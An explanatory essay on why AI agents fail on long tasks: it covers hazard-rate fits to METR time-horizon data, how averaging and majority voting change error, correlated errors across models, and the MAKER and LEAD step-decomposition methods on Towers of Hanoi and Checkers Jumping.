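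### Why unequal difficulty looks like falling risk

Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the risk to change during a task:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. The risk per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this analysis and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis. Hamilton's estimates for models imply an 80% horizon 0.15 to 0.28 times as long as the 50% horizon, so even they do not explain Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09. Ord was puzzled by that gap and suggested that noise might explain it.

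But a falling curve across different tasks doesn't show that the risk falls within any one of them. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this problem in a footnote. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The curve across all the tasks falls even though the risk within each task is constant.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Prediction from a single half-life |
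|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

The average success rate falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, because nearly all the successes beyond a few hours are on easy tasks. The 80% horizon is about 40 minutes and the 50% horizon about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.32 if all tasks had the same half-life. Greater differences in difficulty can lower the ratio further. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, for the type of curve METR fits, a constant risk of failure combined with differences in difficulty could produce any ratio of 0.25 or less. A risk that rises during each task could produce the same curve. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 therefore rules out a single half-life for all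 tasks, but it doesn't rule out a constant risk within each task.

Repeated runs show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, the chance of succeeding in both one-hour runs is then 58%, the same as the average success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is more likely to fail in the second hour of a long run than in the first, so it succeeds in both short runs more often than in one long run. If the risk falls, it succeeds in both short runs less often.

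Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk. When Zhao used pairs of runs started at different times, the intervals lay on the side of rising risk for all five leading models in the older data and for three of the five testable models in the newer data. When Zhao kept only the newer tasks whose human completion times were measured, none of the ten leading models showed clear evidence of rising risk.

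A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, supports the same conclusion. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs was between 2.3 and 2.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon for a single run. It would be 4 times shorter if risk were constant, as the half-life model assumes. The difference is smaller than that because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

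The evidence for rising risk is still tentative. In a single-author preprint, Zhao treats repeated runs as independent, so anything that makes them fail together, such as a shared technical fault, would look like rising risk. Zhao also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length and that a long task is like a short one continued. If longer tasks are harder per minute of human time, the data would look the same even if the risk stayed constant within each task.

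METR's data can't be used to separate these possibilities because its agents never attempt the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues followed one task turn by turn in their running-total experiment, and models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as it went on. A similar test for agents would end a long task at several different points and repeat each version many times.

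## Does making several attempts and voting reduce errors?

Combining several attempts reduces errors that differ between runs, but it cannot remove a mistake the model makes every time. Averaging leaves such a mistake unchanged. Voting can increase errors, because when the model's most common answer is wrong, the vote will almost always select it.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a model answers a question in E independent runs, and software averages the resulting rows of numbers. Each row equals the model's long-run average plus a random departure from it. The long-run average survives the averaging, so the bias stays the same. The departures partly cancel. The variance of their sum is E times the variance of a single run, and dividing the sum by E divides its variance by E². This leaves

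error of an average of E runs = bias² + variance / E

Model 1 in the earlier four-option example answered correctly in four of ten runs and spread its wrong answers evenly across the other three options. Its squared bias was 0.48 and its variance was 0.72.

| Runs averaged | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
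| 32 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The error cannot fall below 0.48, no matter how many runs are averaged. Under the Brier score, error-incoherence is the largest share of a single run's error that averaging can remove. That share is 60% for Model 1 and 40% for Model 2, whose wrong answers all fell on one option. Because error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning, averaging should remove a larger share of the error on questions that take long reasoning.

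Hägele and colleagues tested the formula with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 runs per question and averaged the model's probabilities for the answer options within groups of E runs. They measured bias and variance by comparing ten groups with no runs in common, which limited each group to 32 runs. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, the squared bias stayed the same, and error-incoherence dropped. Averaging independent runs has to produce this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that repeated calls to the model behave as independent runs.

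With cross-entropy in place of the Brier score, the bias fell slightly as the groups grew. Hägele and colleagues attribute this to the tiny number they add to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Their averaging method is probably a second cause. They used the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but the cross-entropy bias is measured from a geometric mean, which arithmetic averaging can shift.

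### When a vote helps

An average of Model 1's runs puts 40% on the right option and 20% on each of the others. The usual way to get a single answer is to take the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency. Unlike averaging, this kind of voting changes the bias. With enough runs, it reduces Model 1's error from 1.2 to 0 but raises Model 2's from 1.2 to 2, the error of an answer that is always wrong.

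With two candidate answers, voting helps if the model is more likely to give the right one than the wrong one in a single run. As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability in a single run. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance of a correct vote tends to 1 if the right answer is more likely, to 0 if it is less likely, and to one half if the two are equally likely. The binomial distribution shows how fast this happens.

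| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 9 runs | Vote of 25 runs | Vote of 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 27% | 15% | 2% |

With more than two candidates, the right answer wins if it is the most common one, so it can win with less than half of the votes when the wrong answers are scattered, as Model 1's are. As the number of runs grows, the accuracy of voting over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states this result formally. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. They conclude that a vote has usually settled within a few dozen runs, and that further runs use more compute without improving accuracy.

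### How an average hides the harm

Voting can raise a benchmark score while making a model less accurate on many of the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 40. With a vote of 25 runs instead of a single run, its accuracy rises from 60% to 85% on the first group and falls from 40% to 15% on the second. Its average score rises from 52% to about 57%, which doesn't show the loss on the second group.

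*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern in two small models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Each model answered every question at least 64 times.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 runs | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
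| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The third row counts every drop in accuracy, however small. A question whose accuracy fell from 2% to 0% with voting counts as much as one whose accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. Both models are also old and only a little better than guessing, which would score 25%. A stronger model's most common answer will be right more often, so voting should lower accuracy on fewer questions.

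In Bahuguna's data, strong agreement among the runs was a poor sign that a vote could be trusted. On the questions where the runs agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried accepting the answer early when at least three quarters of eight trial runs agreed, and taking a full vote otherwise. This used about a third fewer runs but did not improve accuracy.

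More accurate models still make many errors that voting cannot correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models that answered 150 questions 16 times each. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, at least one response was right 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%), and all 16 were wrong the other 57%. Reliably recognising the right answer whenever it appeared would have raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

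If most errors repeat from run to run, voting makes little difference to accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and found that voting over the answers to three identical requests changed accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points. Varying the requests raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same 30 items, but at least two of the models became less accurate on 93 further items.

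### Do different models make different mistakes?

Mixing models can remove some errors that repeating one model cannot. Model 2 chooses the right option, A, in 40% of its runs and B in 60%, so voting over its runs alone settles on B. Suppose a second model chooses A in 40% of its runs and C in 60%. Over equal numbers of runs from both, A gets 40% of the votes and B and C get 30% each. The combined vote is right, although each model would have failed on its own, and the squared bias of the average falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The benefit depends on how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer, and if the second model also prefers B, mixing gains nothing.

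In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

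In a regression, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement on errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers. On HELM, the regression implies about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models.

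Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the models being compared and spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. When a model's probabilities for the options are available, the measure uses them instead of its single choice.

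Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Both studies estimate chance agreement by assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting. But question writers often include an option that fits a common misunderstanding, and people answering independently would also converge on it. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because good models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Some of the measured similarity therefore comes from the questions. Voting still fails when a tempting wrong option gets the most votes, whatever the reason for its appeal.

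### Measurements from 2026

Shared errors reduce the value of each extra voter. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their results, the share of voters who are right has a variance of

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ, not zero, as the number of voters grows. N voters reduce the variance only as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters would.

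*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models that judged other systems' outputs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges shared more of their errors than the others did, even when they came from different companies.

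Errors are much more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula makes the three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. The usual range for human forecasters, according to the paper, is 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If the human figures come from more predictable questions, the comparison exaggerates the difference between models and humans.

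A vote among many models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on average, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but unequal ability must also contribute, since every weak model's vote counted as much as the best model's. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This overstates the group's knowledge, because at least one of 15 guesses on a multiple-choice question will often be right by luck.

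None of these results compares a vote among different models with a vote among the same number of runs of the best model, which is the choice a user faces. They do suggest that the best models to combine are those of similar accuracy from different developers, and that the gain will be smaller than if the models' errors were independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding models gains nothing when their errors are perfectly correlated.

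### Parallel attempts on a long task

Sinha and colleagues used their running-total task, in which larger models stayed accurate for more turns, to test voting. Larger models' advantage may arise because they contain several internal pathways for the same calculation, and the pathways' errors average out. If so, voting over many answers from a smaller model might have the same effect.

In one experiment, researchers sampled several answers at every turn from Gemma 3 12B without reasoning and took the most common one. To compare voting fairly with step-by-step reasoning, they drew enough answers to use about as many tokens as the same model used when it reasoned. Voting improved results only marginally. It did not match a larger model that also answered without reasoning, and it fell far short of step-by-step reasoning.

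Other researchers have found voting competitive with longer reasoning on mathematics and common-sense questions. The running-total task may differ because each answer depends on the one before it. When the model reasons, it can do the lookup and then the addition. When it answers several times in parallel, it has to skip those steps each time and may repeat the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues compared the two methods on only one model and call the evidence preliminary.

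### Work that cannot be repeated or put to a vote

All the methods so far require the model to start again from the same point, which an agent that acts in the world often cannot do. If an agent sends a payment in each of five attempts, the recipient gets five payments. The agent can still propose its next action several times and choose among the proposals by vote before acting, since a proposal changes nothing. Software work is easier to repeat because each attempt can use its own copy of the project.

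Repeating a task also helps only if the attempts have different outcomes. On most of the Toolathlon tasks that Lee analysed, a model failed all three times. Where its results were mixed, a user would still have needed a way to tell a successful run from a failed one.

Voting only works if answers can match. Two correct repairs of the same software fault may have no lines in common, so five attempts can produce five different answers with one vote each. Programs can be compared by running all the repairs on the same inputs and voting on the outputs. Written reports can't be tested this way. A judge model can group reports that take the same position, as Graham and colleagues did with short answers, but the result then depends on the judge. A long report also contains many claims, so a report chosen because its main conclusion matches the majority may still contain errors that the others avoid.

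## Can cutting a long task into single steps remove the errors?

In one experiment, a system called MAKER solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake by making separate calls to a language model for each move and choosing every move by vote. Voting works only when separate answers can match, as they can for single moves but rarely do for long reports. The puzzle also suited the method because the developers knew the procedure in advance and every step was easy for the model.

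Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin built MAKER in 2025. The name stands for "Maximal Agentic decomposition, K-threshold Error mitigation, and Red-flagging", according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). MAKER splits a task into its smallest steps, samples answers to each step until one leads by k votes, and throws away replies that look confused.

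### The puzzle

In Towers of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, drew attention to the puzzle by reporting that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks.

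*Lost in Context* (2026) gives the success rates of five models from 2025, and the table shows the best and the weakest. The last column shows the success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated from the compounding formula, success = pᵗ.

| Disks | Moves | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Step accuracy implied for Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 80% | 99.94% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 52% | 99.84% |
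| 8 | 255 | 55% | 22% | 99.77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 3% | 99.82% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% | 99.90% |

Between 8 and 12 disks, Sonnet's success rate collapses, but its implied accuracy per move hardly changes. An error rate of one or two moves in a thousand is enough to explain the collapse. With 20 disks, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting them all right. Even at 99.99%, the chance would be below 1 in 10⁴⁵.

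### One step of MAKER

Each call starts with an empty context and receives the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The call returns one move and the resulting position, with the position written as three lists of numbers.

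At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had shifted disk 2. The model noted this, moved disk 1 from the first peg to the second, and wrote out the new position, using 256 tokens in all. The software passes the winning answer to the next step. Later calls don't receive the reasoning behind it or any earlier moves.

In the full run, the software drew at least three replies for each step and counted two replies as the same answer only if both the move and the new position matched. It accepted an answer once it led by three votes, for example by 3 to 0 or 4 to 1. The first reply used a temperature of 0 and the later ones a temperature of 0.1. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.)

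Before counting a reply, the software checked that it was no longer than 750 tokens, contained a readable move and position, and listed each of the 20 disks exactly once. If a reply failed any of these checks, the software discarded it and made a new call. It did not check whether the move was legal.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. A particular sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k + j votes to j has probability p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. If the right and wrong votes in that sequence are swapped, the wrong answer wins by the same score, and the new sequence has probability (1 − p)^(k+j) × p^j.

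The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so the total chances of a right and a wrong decision stand in the same ratio. One of the two answers eventually wins, so their chances add up to 1, which gives

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, all of which have to be right,

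chance of success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies the formula to a model that is right in 99% of calls.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step ends wrong | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 34% | about 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.003% |
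| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 90% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by p/(1 − p), which is 99 here. The task can therefore become about 99 times longer, with the same chance of success, for one more vote. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target success rate t it is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

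rounded up to a whole number. The average number of calls per step is about k/(2p − 1), so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. The calls for one step can run at the same time, which means that the duration grows only in proportion to s.

The number of calls needed per step depends much more on step accuracy than on task length. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model with p = 0.999 needs a lead of 3 and about 3 calls per step. At p = 0.9 it needs a lead of 8 and about 10 calls, and at p = 0.6 it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 calls. If there is only one possible wrong answer, as the formula assumes, no lead is large enough when p is 0.5 or below, for the same reason that ordinary voting fails when the wrong answer is more common.

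Two of the assumptions make the formula pessimistic, because wrong answers often differ, which splits their votes, and on many tasks an agent can recover from a wrong step. The assumptions that the calls are independent and that p is the same at every step make it optimistic.

A few unusually difficult steps can make a long task much more likely to fail while barely changing the average error rate. Suppose ten steps in a million have an error rate of 30%, which raises the average by only 3 in a million, and the wrong calls on each step all give the same answer. With a lead of 3, each of these steps ends wrong 7% of the time, so the chance of getting all ten right is 47%.

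### Why give each call only one step?

A call could make ten moves instead of one, and the software could vote on the ten moves as a block. A call that makes m moves gets all of them right with probability pᵐ, so fewer and fewer replies would contain a completely right answer as m grows. MAKER's developers assume that the right block competes with only one wrong block, which is wrong at a single move and has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). All other replies are wasted. The share of useful replies is then

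pᵐ + (1 − p) × p^(m−1) = p^(m−1)

and the expected cost of the whole task is proportional to

s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

Putting m steps into each call multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, the formula gives a factor of 1.09 for ten steps per call, 2.7 for 100, and about 23,000 for 1,000.

These numbers are strong evidence against long calls but weak evidence for limiting each call to one step. The formula also assumes that a ten-step call costs ten times as much as a one-step call, although the model has to read the instructions only once in either case. If the model is accurate, short blocks could therefore be cheaper than single steps. However, the formula leaves out self-conditioning on mistakes earlier in the block, which could lower accuracy.

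### What the developers measured

Before the full run, the developers estimated the error rate per step for several models on puzzles of different sizes. The rates differed between models but changed very little as the number of disks grew. Small models that answer without extended reasoning had error rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models. The openly available gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but its provider was less reliable.

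For gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of 3 was the smallest that gave a predicted success rate of at least 95%. By the formula, that means an error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. The full run took at least 3.1 million calls, and all 1,048,575 decisions were right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have produced no errors. One successful run is consistent with the predicted success rate of at least 95% but cannot confirm it.

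The developers also tested whether errors were independent. They gave gpt-4.1-mini the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. The test was too small to be strong evidence of independence. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each trial would contain about ten errors. If one in ten of those recurred on the same step, the two trials would share one error on average, and more than a third of the time they would share none.

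Some errors recurred in the full run. To study them, the developers let the first two replies at every step run to 2,048 tokens and recorded how often both were wrong. If the errors had been independent, both replies would have been wrong at one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting.

Discarding these replies reduced shared errors. Replies up to about 700 tokens long were wrong roughly once in 1,000, while longer ones were wrong about once in ten. Long replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but they contributed heavily to the steps where two votes were wrong. This supports treating an unusually long run as a warning sign.

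One reply, at step 539,011, shows how this kind of confusion develops. The model correctly identified disk 1 as the top disk on the second peg, but then considered moving disk 2 from underneath it. That gave it three apparently legal moves where the strategy should leave only one. It went over the rules repeatedly until it reached the token limit.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. The lists give the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Disk 14 was first on its list and therefore at the bottom, but some replies treated it as the top disk. They moved disk 13 onto that peg instead of making the correct move with disk 2.

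Those replies chose the same wrong move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list, so the software counted them as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes and the result would have been closer. When the developers drew more replies after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing, so the model did not get this step wrong in most runs. For other tasks, the developers suggest rewording the instructions between calls, in case one wording repeatedly causes the same mistake.

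### How much is due to splitting and how much to voting?

The developers did not repeat the 20-disk puzzle with one part of the method removed, but the error rates allow a rough estimate of how much voting contributes. At 1 error in 1,000 steps, single-step calls without voting would have a 50% horizon of 693 steps, which is between the lengths of the nine-disk and ten-disk puzzles. Voting with a lead of 3 would reduce the error rate to about 1 in a billion if the calls are independent, and extend the horizon to roughly 690 million steps. By this estimate, voting accounts for nearly all of the added length.

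Voting would be useless without splitting, however, because a vote among whole solutions to the 20-disk puzzle would almost never include a correct one. Splitting makes the correct answer common enough to win the vote at each step, and it keeps earlier reasoning and discarded mistakes out of the context. For a step that fails once in 1,000 calls, error-incoherence is 0.999, so almost all of the error is the kind that voting removes. MAKER removes it before it can affect the next step.

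Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested splitting without voting on Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, always giving the model the strategy. They compared a single reply for the whole task, repeated calls in which the model chose how many moves to make, and calls for one move each. Single-move calls generally did best, although GPT-5.2 did better with the repeated longer calls on large puzzles. The longer calls also started from a fresh context, so Pushkin and Abbé attribute most of the gain to isolating each step rather than to keeping the context short.

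They also sampled o4-mini 25 times on each move of Towers of Hanoi to estimate how often it got that move wrong. With up to 12 disks, no move had an error rate above 8%. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that voting works well on this puzzle because errors are rare on every move. Voting failed on their second puzzle, where the model got some moves wrong most of the time.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) relates MAKER to a theory of networks in which agents check one another's partial results. In that theory, splitting a task and checking every part can keep errors close to zero even when many steps depend on one another. According to the paper, the match is only structural, because MAKER repeats a random process while the theory assumes checks that are never wrong. The paper therefore adds no evidence that voting would work on steps where repeated calls make the same mistake.

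### What the developers supplied

MAKER's developers gave it the strategy for solving the puzzle and defined each step as a single move. They wanted to test a model's ability to carry out clear instructions separately from its ability to devise a plan. Cognizant likewise describes the result as executing a known plan, and names idea generation and planning as what comes next.

The puzzle's state is also compact: three short lists and the previous move contain everything needed for the next call, however many moves came before. The model did have to copy the position correctly each time, and doing so across a million handovers is part of the achievement. An agent repairing software has no such compact state, because its next action may depend on thousands of files and on what it learned from earlier attempts.

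Comparing answers was equally simple because each step had exactly one right move and one right position. The developers could therefore calculate the right answers in advance, measure the model's error rate on a sample, and choose k before paying for the full run. Measuring the error rate matters on an unfamiliar task because a user who assumed 99.9% accuracy and set k to 3 would expect a 99.9% success rate over a million steps, but would get 34% if the true accuracy were 99%.

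The choice of puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, raises a different doubt. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker (2025) argues that what matters is whether systems built with language models can play it, and that they have been able to for several generations of models. He had asked a coding tool to build the game. Pushkin and Abbé cite work showing that models that fail to write out a long solution can write a short program that produces it.

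MAKER is thus an extremely expensive way to solve this puzzle. Cognizant claims that it achieves something no single model can, but a single model could do it if allowed to write and run a program. The experiment is more useful as evidence that many unreliable calls can form a reliable chain, which would be valuable for work that no simple program can do. But such work is less likely to have small, easy steps with answers that can be compared exactly.

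The developers also suggest a safety benefit, because a call given only one small step is easier to restrict and audit than an agent in charge of a whole project, and most of the calls can use weaker models. They did not test this. Each step of a harmful task may look harmless alone, so someone would still have to check the steps' combined effect.

### Other tasks

In a preliminary experiment, the developers had the model itself split up the task of multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some calls proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the simpler problems. With the number of levels fixed at five, accuracy rose as the developers required more votes, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. Because the splitting stayed the same, this tests voting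 more directly than the Hanoi run does, although multiplication also has well-known methods for dividing it up.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design to compute an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, through a fixed series of operations on whole numbers. One model, the driver, works through 196 calls in order and keeps track of its progress. For each operation, three worker calls with no memory compute the value separately, and the majority answer goes back to the driver. A tie leads to another round. Both roles use the openly available model gpt-oss-120b.

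The workers sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple of a number when they had to keep a result within a fixed range. They often corrected this while reasoning, and the vote corrected errors that remained in a single sample. The driver and workers computed the hash themselves, and an ordinary program only recorded whether each operation was right.

If each worker were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a majority vote of three workers on each operation would raise the chance of completing all 196 operations correctly from 14% to 94%. But the task is thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk puzzle and, like that puzzle, follows a fixed procedure with one right value at every step.

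## When does splitting a task fail to help?

Splitting a task into single steps stops working when the model gets one of the steps wrong most of the time. The next call has no way to detect the error, and voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be selected. On less regular work, splitting also fails when the parts depend on one another, or when the model lacks knowledge that rearranging the question can't supply.

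### A short puzzle with a few hard steps

The second puzzle in the study by Pushkin and Abbé is Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells has n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and an empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours. A checker can only move forward into the empty cell, either from the cell next to it or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. For n = 13 that is 195 moves, compared with more than a million in the puzzle that MAKER solved.

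As on Towers of Hanoi, the models were given the strategy, and atomic decomposition was generally more reliable than longer replies. In atomic decomposition, each move gets a separate call that shows the model only the current board. But o4-mini completed only 14% of its runs this way for n = 11, and none for n = 12.

A few hard steps caused the failures. Error rates were close to zero on most moves, but o4-mini got some moves wrong in more than half of runs from n = 12, and GPT-5.2 did so at n = 15.

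On one of o4-mini's hardest steps for n = 13, 50 calls produced only two answers, one 33 times and the other 17. Both contained the right move. o4-mini usually erred when writing out the new board, omitting one checker from a long row of reds, so the board was one cell short. The more common answer was presumably the wrong one, because the hardest steps had error rates above 50%.

If so, a single call gets this step right 34% of the time. The right answer then has only a 12% chance of winning a vote that ends when one answer leads by three, according to the formula used for MAKER, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. The step's error-incoherence under the Brier score is 0.34, so about two thirds of its error is bias, compared with almost none on a typical step of MAKER's puzzle.

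Splitting a task into isolated calls prevents the model from recovering from an earlier error. If one call returns a board with a checker missing, the next call uses it as the true position because its input doesn't include the earlier boards. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". Even if a model is nearly perfect on the other 194 moves, it can't complete the puzzle more often than it gets the hardest move right.

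Success depends less on the length of the puzzle than on the particular boards that come up. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time for n = 14 and 96% of the time for n = 16, but never for n = 15. If the error rate per move were constant, success would fall steadily as n grew.

In a separate test, o4-mini had to either choose a move and carry it out or carry out a move it was given. With 32 votes per step, it did about equally well at both, so it usually chose the right move, and its difficulty was writing down the result. GPT-5.2 tended to make the opposite mistake, adding a blue checker to a long row.

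Different models also failed on largely different steps. Pushkin and Abbé compared how each model's errors were distributed over the moves for n = 13, and found that the distributions differed much more between models than between separate sets of runs by one model. They suggest combining models, but did not test this. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, accurate models tend to share their wrong answers. This may be because miscounting a row of identical letters depends more on the individual model, for example on how it divides text into tokens, than repeating a common misconception does.

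### Looking a few moves ahead

A longer reply can get a model past a hard step. Pushkin and Abbé think this is why GPT-5.2 did better with longer replies on larger puzzles. For n = 15, it got the hardest step right half of the time when its reply began at that step, 74% of the time when the reply began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. A correct start made the following moves more reliable, which is the reverse of self-conditioning, where earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes.

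Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), uses this effect. For each step, the software first collects n answers from single-move calls and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it samples sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It replaces any sequence from the earlier position that doesn't reproduce the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

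The table gives the percentage of runs that solved Checkers Jumping. There were 50 runs for each result.

| Model | n | Single-move calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
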